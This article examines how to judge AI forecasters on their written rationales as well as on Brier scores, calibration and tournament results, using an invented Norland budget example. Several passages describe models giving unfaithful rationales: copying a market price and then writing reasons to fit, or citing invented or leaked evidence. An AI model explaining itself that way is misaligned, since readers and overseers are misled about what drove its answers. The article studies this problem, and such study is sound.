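# Judging AI forecasters by their reasoning as well as their accuracy

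## What a forecast and its rationale are, and what each can be graded on

A forecast is a probability that a person or a program gives to a future event, and a rationale is the written explanation that goes with it. Forecasting tournaments have produced many of both. In these contests, entrants give probabilities on questions about politics, economics and war, and organisers score them once the outcomes are known. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies one such tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015 and produced 424,764 rationales. The tournament's organisers also identified superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

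Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make forecasts and write rationales for them. Several are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on one ongoing test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a contest in which professional forecasters beat the best bots by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes the rationales of three commercial systems alongside forecasts by human experts.

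Most tests grade only the probability, and grading the explanation is a separate task. Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) point out in *WorldReasoner* that a model can get an answer right from memory, or while citing evidence that does not exist.

### One question from start to finish

Norland is an invented country whose parliament has to pass a budget every year. On 1 December 2025, someone asks a model, "Will the parliament of Norland pass the 2026 budget by 31 December 2025?" The question comes with resolution criteria, which define in advance what counts as a yes. The answer is yes if the official gazette records a final vote in favour, dated 31 December or earlier. An emergency spending law does not count. Without that exclusion, two honest readers could disagree about whether the forecast came true.

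*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as estimating P(Z = 1 | I), where Z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and I is the information available before the forecast. Under this definition, a valid forecast depends only on I. Builders of forecasting systems put the same condition into their prompts. The prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026), a project that trains models to forecast, contains the question, the resolution criteria and a forecast date, with instructions to treat that date as today.

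A model could answer from memory alone, but most forecasting systems put it in a harness, a program that runs its searches, prompts and memory. The harness in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) has three tools, for finding articles, reading them in full and running code, and none of the articles date from after the forecast. Harnesses also differ in what they let the model keep. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026), the model decides when to condense its work into a short record of its current probability, its evidence, its past searches and what is left to look up. The harness then deletes the raw search results, and the model continues from the record.

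In the Norland case, the model runs three searches. The official gazette shows that parliament passed 16 of its last 20 budgets on time, and that governments with a majority did so 12 times out of 14. According to news reports, the present government has a majority only with the votes of a small farmers' party, whose leader threatened on 27 November to vote against the budget unless fuel duty falls. The last search finds a price of 80% on a prediction market, a site where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability.

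The model then calculates a probability, starting from the base rate, which is how often events of a given class have happened in the past. Here the base rate is 16 out of 20, or odds of 4 to 1. The odds were 6 to 1 under majority governments, so the model multiplies by 1.5. It guesses that a threat like the farmers' is 1.5 times as common in years with a late budget as in years with a timely one, so it divides by 1.5. That brings the odds back to 4 to 1, and the model submits a forecast of 0.8. Its reasoning trace is the record of all this work, including the searches, notes and half-finished estimates.

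The reader gets a much shorter account: "Norland's parliament passed 16 of its last 20 budgets on time. The government's majority makes a timely vote a little more likely than that, and the farmers' threat makes it a little less likely. My forecast is 80%." On 18 December parliament passes the budget, and the question resolves yes.

### Scoring the probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Norland forecast scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If the vote had slipped into January, it would have scored 0.8², or 0.64. Testers average the score over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. As an example of a good score, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, give the superforecasters' average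 on ForecastBench as 0.086, after adjusting for question difficulty.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe, however they arrived at it. Lower scores are better, and *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) gives the expected score of someone who believes p but states q as p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term reflects the uncertainty of the event and doesn't depend on q. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who believes 0.8 can expect a score of 0.16 for stating 0.8, 0.17 for stating 0.9 and 0.20 for stating 1. If the rule instead used the distance between forecast and outcome without squaring it, the same forecaster could expect 0.32 for stating 0.8 and only 0.20 for stating 1, and so would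 do better by exaggerating.

It takes many outcomes to show whether 80% was the right number, since a single yes or no is compatible with it. A forecaster has good calibration if about 80% of the events they rate at 80% happen, about 30% of those they rate at 30% happen, and so on. But someone who had said 80% about Norland's budget in each of the last 20 years would have perfect calibration without ever having told a late year from a timely one. The ability to tell them apart is called discrimination, and the Brier score rewards both discrimination and calibration.

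### Live evaluation and backtests

The timing of scoring matters nearly as much as the method. Live evaluation means scoring forecasts made before the outcome occurred. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call it the gold standard but add that it can take months or years, which makes it hard to use for comparing current models.

The quick alternative is a backtest. The tester takes questions that have already resolved, picks a cutoff date, withholds all later information from the model and scores the answers at once. For example, someone could put the Norland question to a model in the summer of 2026 with a cutoff date of 1 December 2025. By then the answer will have been in the gazette for half a year. It may also be in the model's training data if the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which that data nominally ends, falls after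 the vote. Leakage is any information from after the test's cutoff date that reaches the forecaster, whether through its memory or its searches. A model with a leak can score well on the Norland question even if it can't forecast next year's budget.

### What "a good rationale" can mean

People who praise a rationale may have any of four properties in mind.

Soundness is whether the stated evidence and inferences support the stated probability. Many model rationales are hard to judge for soundness because they list evidence, weigh it in prose and attach a probability without showing how one led to the other. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls this narrative aggregation. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, for example, the blogger asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve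 by 2040. The system returned 7%, with 212 sources and a list of four obstacles, including the number of cold viruses and people's reluctance to use a nasal spray every day. The list contains plenty of figures, but it doesn't give any obstacle a probability or weight of its own. The obstacles may well support 7%, but they would support 3% or 15% to about the same degree.

Cao and colleagues' remedy works like the Norland calculation. The model first derives a base probability and converts it to odds. It then assigns each further factor a multiplier, which is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not. Multiplying the base odds by all the multipliers gives the final odds o, and the forecast is o/(1 + o). The harness also makes the model check whether a factor is already part of the base probability, and whether two factors share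 a single cause. For example, if all 20 of Norland's past budgets had come from majority governments, the base rate would already include the effect of a majority, and multiplying by 1.5 would count it twice.

Grounding is whether the facts in a rationale are true, have a source, and could have been known at the forecast date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) makes the last condition precise by splitting a rationale into single claims and dating each one to when it could first have been publicly known. A claim counts as a leak if that date falls after the cutoff date.

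Faithfulness is whether the rationale states what actually moved the model's forecast, and persuasiveness is how convincing readers find the rationale. Researchers who study explanations of AI systems have long distinguished the two, often calling persuasiveness "plausibility". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) points out that an explanation can have either property without the other, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines persuasiveness so that it doesn't depend on whether the model was right.

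All four can come apart. Each rationale below accompanies the same 80% forecast for Norland's budget, and each has exactly one fault.

> Parliament passed last year's budget nine days late. Late and timely years even out in the long run, so a timely one is due. I put the chance that this year's budget passes on time at 80%.

This rationale is unsound because a late budget last year does not make a timely one "due", and nothing in the text justifies 80% rather than 60%. It is unsound even though the gazette does record the late vote, the model did reach its number this way, and many readers would find it convincing.

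> The farmers' party signed an agreement on 28 November to vote for the budget. Parties in Norland have kept four in five such agreements. My forecast is 80%.

This rationale fails on grounding because the model invented the agreement. The model did rely on the agreement, and 80% would have been a reasonable conclusion if it had existed. A true fact can also fail on grounding, for example if a model in a backtest with a cutoff date of 1 December cites the budget committee's approval of the text on 9 December.

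> Parliament passed 16 of its last 20 budgets on time. The government's majority raises the chance that it will do so again, and the farmers' threat lowers it by about the same amount, so my forecast is 80%.

Every sentence of this rationale holds up when checked, and it is almost the same as the one in the original story. But suppose the model copied its 80% from the prediction market and then wrote reasons to fit. The rationale would still be sound, well sourced and easy to believe, but it would be unfaithful because the model didn't use those reasons to reach its forecast.

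> Gazette: 16/20, 4:1. Maj. govts 12/14, ×1.5. Farmers (press, 27 Nov.), ÷1.5. Net 4:1. 80%.

This is the calculation the model actually made, and its only fault is that almost no one would find it convincing. Readers tend to prefer longer rationales. In the tournament that Karvetski and colleagues studied, people rated longer rationales more highly, although length was almost unrelated to a forecast's accuracy.

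Each of the four earns 0.04 when the budget passes, and each would have earned 0.64 if it had not.

Which fault matters most depends on what the reader wants to do. A copied market price may be good enough for someone who needs one number on one day, but it causes problems for a reader who uses the reasons. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical test: people who have read a faithful explanation should get better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions. If the farmers withdrew their threat on 10 December, a reader who believed the rationale would expect a new forecast to rise to 6 to 1, or about 86%, but the model that copies the market would stay at 80% until the price moved. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives a more serious example, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation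 gives the real reasons for it. In that situation, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

### The rationale and the trace behind it

Readers can't detect an unfaithful rationale from its text alone, since an honest rationale and one from a model that copied its forecast can be identical word for word. Checking the reasoning trace would help somewhat in the Norland example, because it would show that the model opened the market page, which the rationale doesn't mention.

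But outsiders often cannot see the whole trace. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tells developers that the reasoning text they receive is always a summary, and that many of its models return no reasoning text by default. A harness may also discard material as it runs, as Chai and colleagues' harness does with raw search results.

Xu and colleagues caution that a coherent trace need not be faithful, because a model can reach conclusions that its earlier steps do not support. Suppose a Norland trace is complete, with both the market price and the calculation. The model may have chosen a factor of exactly 1.5 for the farmers' threat as an honest judgement, or because it brought the answer back to 80%. The text would be the same either way, so it takes an experiment to tell which reason applied, such as hiding the market page and asking again. Such tests are also indirect, and according to *Enhancing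 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) they rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary across tasks and models.

Accuracy, by contrast, is easy to measure once the events have resolved, but two early studies give reason not to treat it as a measure of the reasoning too. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had the model GPT-5.4 predict the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. A prompt designed by legal experts made its reasoning more comprehensive but did not make its predictions more accurate. Chai and colleagues checked model traces by hand and found that those with errors in the process predicted the right outcome about as often as those without. The legal study is small, and the hand-checked traces cover only 30 questions. Still, the results raise the question of whether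 a model's accuracy is a reason to trust the rationale it gives.

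## What accuracy scores can and cannot show about reasoning

A forecaster can get a low Brier score by understanding individual events, by knowing base rates or by answering easy questions. A formula that *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) traces to a 1973 paper by Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, helps to tell these apart:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + outcome uncertainty

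To calculate the three parts, we group forecasts that have the same stated probability, p. The share of events in a group that happened is g, and the share of all events that happened is b. Calibration error is the average of (p − g)² over all forecasts, and discrimination is the average of (g − b)². Outcome uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the questions. MacKay (2025) proves the formula in a few lines in *Who has the best probabilities?* by expanding the squares.

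Suppose three people had forecast whether each of Norland's 20 past budgets would pass on time, and 16 did. Ada says 80% every year. Boris says 86% when the government has a majority and 67% when it doesn't, which matches how often budgets passed on time in each case (12 out of 14 and 4 out of 6). Clara also considers whether the government has a majority, but she says 100% when it does and 50% when it doesn't.

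| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Boris | 0 | 0.008 | 0.160 | 0.152 |
| Clara | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.160 | 0.175 |

Clara tells the years apart exactly as well as Boris does, but she is overconfident, so she scores worse than Ada, who knows nothing about any particular year. Boris understands something real about Norland's politics, but this improves his score by only 0.008.

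### Comparing a score with a baseline

Ada's method can produce scores that look very good. Where 5% of events happen, someone who always forecasts 0.05 has perfect calibration, no discrimination and a Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. The superforecasters had a worse score on ForecastBench, 0.086, but they were answering harder questions. Astral Codex Ten similarly points out that a 100% hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

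An accuracy score needs a baseline from the same questions. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), for example, uses a linguistic model to forecast whether a new word will appear at least once in a given community in a given year. The model gets a Brier score of 0.067. The words appeared in 90.2% of cases, so forecasting 90.2% every time would have scored 0.088. The model's achievement is the reduction from 0.088 to 0.067, or about a quarter. Statisticians call that fraction the skill score.

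Skill scores still don't make different sets of questions comparable. MacKay compares a wet place, where it rains on half of all days and the baseline score is 0.25, with a dry place, where it rains on one day in ten and the baseline is 0.09. Being wrong by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the average score in both places, but that is 4% of the baseline in the wet place and 11% in the dry one. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across tournaments with different events.

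A tougher baseline is the price on a prediction market. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) subtracts a forecaster's Brier score from the market's on the same questions, so a program that copies the price gets exactly zero. A positive result over enough questions is good evidence that the forecaster has information the market lacks, or uses the same information better. Without such a comparison, copying can look like skill. MacKay was leading a football forecasting contest at the University of York when he noticed that his cautious final forecasts were almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities. The head of department, who was in second place, had submitted probabilities from the bookmakers' odds throughout.

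However, a forecaster can reason well and still beat the baseline only narrowly. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that most forecasting questions are about as chaotic as next month's weather, so a very simple rule does nearly as well as any amount of thought. If the favourite in every match has a 60% chance of winning, a forecaster who knows this can expect a score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

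### How many questions it takes

Luck adds a lot of noise to these small differences. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and one person forecasts 0.7 while another forecasts 0.8. If it happens, they score 0.09 and 0.04, so the worse forecaster scores better by 0.05. If it doesn't, they score 0.49 and 0.64, so the better forecaster scores better by 0.15. The better forecaster's average advantage is 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.01 per question, even though the worse forecaster scores better on 70% of such questions.

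The advantage on a single question is either −0.05 or 0.15. Its standard deviation, which is how far it typically strays from the average, is 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092. Dividing this by √n gives the standard error of the average advantage over n independent questions. Researchers commonly want an average advantage of at least two standard errors before they treat it as real, so an average advantage of 0.01 would need at least 336 questions.

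Even with 336 questions, the observed gap will fall short of the threshold about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. An 80% chance of reaching the threshold requires about 680 questions. The number of questions needed also rises steeply as forecasts get closer to the truth. If the worse forecaster had said 0.75 instead of 0.8, the 336 would become 1,344.

These calculations assume that both people answer the same questions. If they answered separate sets of the same kind, each would need to answer 4,368 questions instead of 336, because the same luck would no longer affect both. This is why *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models in pairs, using only the questions that both answered. It doesn't replace missing forecasts with 50% or a model's average, because models fail to answer some questions more often than others, and filling the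 gaps would bias the comparison.

Studies of human contests give similar numbers. According to *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023), a contestant whose typical error is 15 percentage points beats one whose typical error is 20 points only about 75% of the time over 100 questions. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) simulated a contest in which the real winner's forecast probabilities were exactly right. That forecaster would have needed about 576 matches, rather than the World Cup's 64, for a 95% chance of finishing first.

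In a large contest, one of the many weaker entrants is likely to get lucky. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) found in simulations that the winner is less likely to be one of the few best forecasters than intuition suggests. A model could also reach the top of a long leaderboard through luck.

Correlated questions make all of this worse. For instance, the result of the 2024 US election would have affected the answers to dozens of questions about 2025, so a forecaster who misjudged it in advance would have been wrong on many of them at once. If the score differences on every pair of questions have a correlation of r, then n questions provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r at 0.05, 336 questions are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and adding more questions can never raise that number above 20. Most question sets are less correlated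 than that, but Paleka and colleagues point out that an event like COVID-19 could affect nearly every question with real-world relevance.

### Metrics that reward the wrong behaviour

Correlation between questions also gives contestants a reason to gamble. Suppose 100 questions all resolve yes if one party wins an election and no if the other does, and each party has an even chance. An honest forecaster says 50% to everything and scores 0.25. A gambler who says 100% to everything has an expected score of 0.5, which is much worse, but has an even chance of a perfect score and first place. Paleka and colleagues call this a winner's curse, because the top model among many with different biases may owe its place to overconfidence. They quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted to structuring answers to maximise the chance of winning. They propose testing each forecaster in several separate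 periods, so that one lucky guess about an election can't determine the whole result.

Calibration can mislead on its own. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 questions, each about whether a particular cardinal will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because one of the 100 becomes pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. One of the five front-runners becomes pope, which is 20% rather than the forecast 10%, so this forecaster's calibration is worse even though the forecasts are far more useful. In this case, the better-informed forecaster still gets the better (lower) full Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

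But averaging Brier scores across different kinds of question gives some skills much more weight than others. In another of their examples, half the questions are coin flips and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and no insight into the coin flips averages 0.125. A forecaster with no insight into the rare events who scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the coin flips averages about 0.1, so ranks higher. A user who cares mainly about rare disasters would therefore choose the wrong forecaster if they went by the average score.

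Hit rates give forecasts of 51% and 99% the same credit when the event happens. Making scores easier to read can also weaken the incentive to forecast honestly. ForecastBench has adopted the Brier Index, which Kučinskas and colleagues define as 100% × (1 − √Brier score). They say it keeps the Brier score's incentive for honesty, but a commenter noted that for a single question the index depends on the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. The commenter is right about that case, though the incentive to exaggerate fades as the number of questions grows.

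### When a base rate is enough

A forecast equal to the base rate may be exactly right. Forecasting training teaches people to start with the outside view, asking how similar events have usually turned out before looking at the details of the case. The skill lies partly in choosing which events count as similar. Philip Tetlock, who led the research that identified superforecasters, gives the example of whether Greece would leave the euro. That question could be grouped with failed negotiations, countries withdrawing from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Readers can dispute the choice only if the rationale states it, because they can't infer it from the probability alone.

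After finding the base rate, the forecaster has to decide whether anything about the case justifies moving away from it. MacKay compares leaving the base rate to placing a bet, since it improves accuracy only if the departures correlate with what happens. If the evidence should move the probability by d and the forecaster moves it by e, the move improves the expected score by 2de − e². A move in the right direction therefore helps if it is less than twice the right size. If the evidence is worthless, d is zero and any move worsens the expected score by e².

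Suppose Norland's supreme court has upheld 70 of the last 100 rulings it reviewed, and the only news about the next case is that the appellant's lawyer expects to win. Lawyers say this about as often before defeats as before victories, so the statement should not change the odds. The rationale "70 out of 100, and the lawyer's confidence isn't evidence either way" is brief and sound. A forecaster who drops to 50% because of the lawyer's statement will have a Brier score that is worse by 0.04 (0.2²), on average, than one who stays at 70%.

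The opposite mistake is to stay at the base rate despite strong evidence about the case. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, gives the example of a news article saying that a building's foundation is shifting and the building is slowly tilting. This is clearly bad for the property's value but hard to fit into a statistical model. Suppose 20% of buildings in a city lose value in a given year, odds of 1 to 4, and reports of tilting are 30 times as common for buildings that lose value as for the rest. The odds become 30 to 4, or about 88%. A forecaster who stays at 20% makes a serious error, with an expected Brier score on that question 0.47 worse than if they had forecast 88%.

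Yet this error would barely show in a track record. If one building in 200 is tilting, the error adds only 0.0023 to the forecaster's average score, and detecting a gap of that size at two standard errors takes about 1,500 questions. A reader of the rationale for the tilting building could spot the problem at once, because the rationale would not mention the tilt.

### The argument over whether rationales matter

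In spring 2024 a co-founder of FutureSearch published *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, arguing that forecasters' facts, reasons and models are often worth more than their probabilities, and that most of this value is lost. FutureSearch sells forecasts with written reasons, so its co-founder had a commercial interest in this conclusion. The post cites *Probability Is Not A Substitute For Reasoning*, an essay by Ben Landau-Taylor of the research firm Bismarck Analysis. Landau-Taylor was concerned that combined forecasts are useful only under certain conditions, which forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are far from meeting.

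Part of the post's complaint is that tournaments need many questions, typically 30 or more, to identify the best forecasters statistically. Few entrants can spend ten hours on each question, so the best strategy is to get every forecast roughly right and move on. Having enough questions to make scores informative therefore tends to result in thin rationales.

One reason to grade rationales is that readers usually have to judge a forecast before anyone knows the outcome. A good record shows that the forecaster's errors are small on average, but it can't show whether this forecast is one of the exceptions.

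Waiting for the outcome is not always possible either. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that nobody will ever score a correct forecast of human extinction. They also show that a forecaster's record is weak evidence of how well they forecast rare events. They compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who also knows it but never states less than 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, they calculate that the first would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of the better Brier score. The number is that large mostly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough, which is still far more than any human has on record.

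A forecaster's record may also fail to carry over to a new kind of question. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the claim, because the record is no evidence of skill at forecasting alien landings. AI models can have a milder version of this problem. Paleka and colleagues describe an early set of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, 3,220 of which came from a single database of armed conflicts. A strong score on that set would be weak evidence of how well a model forecasts drug trials.

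Reasons also help people combine forecasts. A commenter on the FutureSearch post gives the example of a president whose advisers each give a 70% chance that a terrorist leader is at a certain location. The president can't tell from the numbers alone how to combine them. If three advisers started from even odds and relied on independent evidence, their combined odds are (7/3)³ to 1, a probability of about 93%. If all three read the same report, the probability is still 70%.

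The opposing case is that most users need only a forecaster's record on similar questions. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, makes this case in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, with the forecasting team Samotsvety as his example. If the team puts a 17% chance on a president's impeachment, an oil trader will do better over the long run by using that number than by guessing, whether or not the team explains it. Another commenter on the FutureSearch post points out that people use weather forecasts every day without understanding how meteorologists produce them, and adds that rationales take time to write. Numbers without explanations also let people follow changes in a crowd's view, a use that *a case for nuanced risk assessment* defends against Narayanan and Kapoor.

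Alexander also rejects the phrase "a substitute for reasoning". In his view, a probability is the output of reasoning, good or bad, and quoting an expert's probability is like saying that climatologists believe in global warming. The listener learns that an informed person found some arguments convincing, and can read those arguments if they want to. This works if the arguments exist somewhere and are the ones that led to the number. A reader who asks a model for its reasons may receive fluent text that had no part in producing the forecast.

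The strongest reason to be wary of rationales is that readers may trust them more than they should. The commenter who raised weather forecasts doubted that AI-written rationales would reassure sceptics, who might complain about hallucinations instead of invented numbers. Another commenter wanted to reward whoever persuades the most readers to change their forecasts, with extra credit if those forecasts improve. Without the extra credit, the scheme would reward only persuasiveness. Readers can also put too much trust in bare numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people find risks more credible when they are expressed in numbers rather than words, even when the numbers are guesses.

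The case for relying on accuracy records is convincing for weather forecasts, where the questions are alike and the answers arrive daily. It is weaker for most political and scientific questions, because telling a good forecaster from a slightly worse one takes hundreds of independent outcomes on similar questions. Few users have a record that long, and officials who do may still need reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a forecast owes the public an explanation, which has to come from the forecaster.

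A commenter who works in drug research proposes a way to use rationales without rewarding eloquence. A grader judges whether the evidence established each claim the forecast depends on or only suggested it. The grader seals the verdict before the outcome is known and uses only what people could have known at the time, so that a lucky forecast isn't later mistaken for a well-reasoned one.

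## Live tournaments between models and people

In a live tournament, nobody knows the answers when forecasters submit their probabilities, so leaked answers can't explain a good score. Two ongoing series use this design to compare AI systems with skilled people: ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and FutureEval, run by the online forecasting platform Metaculus. In 2026, the best AI systems performed about as well as their human opponents in both series.

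### ForecastBench

The institute releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates with data from sources such as economic statistics, share prices, Wikipedia and a database of political violence. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give an example from September 2025 in *How well can large language models predict the future?*: would the Philippines have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30 days over the previous year? The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One asked whether the US would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026.

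In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) ask for up to eight forecasts on each dataset question, for dates between a week and ten years ahead, and one forecast on each market question. They explain that entrants get the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, which makes it impractical for people to make the forecasts by hand.

The human forecasts date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters between them answered a sample of 200 questions. The superforecasters clearly beat the best model then available, and the models did only about as well as the median forecast of the general public. By October 2025 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. A few months later, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, put the gap between superforecasters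 and the best systems at 0.017.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top one came from the company Cassi, whose harness breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model turn their reasoning into a final number. The institute's test comparing Cassi's system with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 41% of the time. The p-values for the other systems were 0.15 and 0.16 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The data therefore can't rule out that these systems equal the superforecasters, but they don't prove it either. The institute says its results fit parity better than an AI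 lead.

### Comparing 2026 with 2024

The superforecasters and the latest systems have answered no questions in common, so the institute compares them using scores adjusted for question difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. In *The Copier Line* (2026), an analyst who posts as Dominus reconstructed the calculation from the benchmark's public data. Dominus reports that 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on these and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. A newer system counts as equally good if it beats the market by the same margin on different questions two years later.

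Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates the difficulty of each question and the skill of each forecaster together. AI models that answered both older and newer questions link the two sets. If an AI model lost to the superforecasters by 0.03 in 2024, and a newer system beats that model by 0.03 in 2026, the newer system is estimated to match the superforecasters. The institute warns that the estimate becomes less reliable as time passes and more links are needed.

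The market half of the comparison also relies on a small sample. Telling two good forecasters apart can take hundreds of questions, but the superforecasters have only 57 resolved market questions, compared with 521 resolved dataset questions, and the two halves count equally.

The most vocal critic of the parity claim is Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in superforecasters staying ahead because it sells their forecasts to governments and businesses. Its *Not So Fast*, published a week after the institute's announcement, objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts. It cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals. An earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, adds that participants faced many questions under severe time pressure. About eight people answered each question, while even a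 basic commercial order gets at least 16 forecasters.

These are good reasons to think that superforecasters can do better than their 2024 score. But the design helped them by comparing a single model with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post raised this objection, which applies less to Cassi's system because it combines several models.

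Good Judgment also cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals were still beating AI "by a large margin". That was accurate at the time, but Metaculus's next two sets of results showed almost no margin.

The institute had already listed the age of the human forecasts as a caveat. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, along with updated dataset questions, but appears not to have published the results by early December. Good Judgment expects that repeating the old design would only "reset the clock". It would prefer a contest with regular updating and questions proposed by real decision-makers.

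### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

FutureEval avoids the time gap by giving people and bots the same questions at the same time. In early 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The professionals had three days per question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had the last 90 minutes of that period and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

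Metaculus then compared a team of all ten professionals with a team of the ten bots that had scored best on the questions the professionals did not answer. Bots therefore couldn't get onto the team through lucky answers to the questions used in the comparison. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score for a question that resolves yes is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability). If it resolves no, the formula uses the probabilities of no. Suppose the professionals gave Norland's budget an 80% chance of passing and the bots gave it 70%. If the budget passes, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13. If it fails, they score 100 × ln(0.3/0.2), or about 41. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative average means the professionals did better.

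| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome, on (geometric) average, about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. By spring 2026 that figure was about 99%. For summer, Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, which implies the wide interval in the last row. The true gap could therefore be several points in either direction, and chance could easily explain the change since spring.

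Parity also holds only for a team of the best bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. In spring they had taken nine of the top ten.

Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, the platform's most popular tournament for human forecasters, although they can't win prizes. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a system from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. The fall Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

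De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches. A high rank among all entrants can be less impressive than it sounds. In Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), one of the platform's own bots finished the spring Cup in 33rd place among 1,130 people, or in the top 3%. Only 54 of those people answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot ranked 33rd among them too. Copying other forecasters is also easier in the Cup than in FutureEval. The median of all forecasters on Metaculus has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016, so a bot that could see and repeat that median would probably do well.

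### Base rates and looking things up

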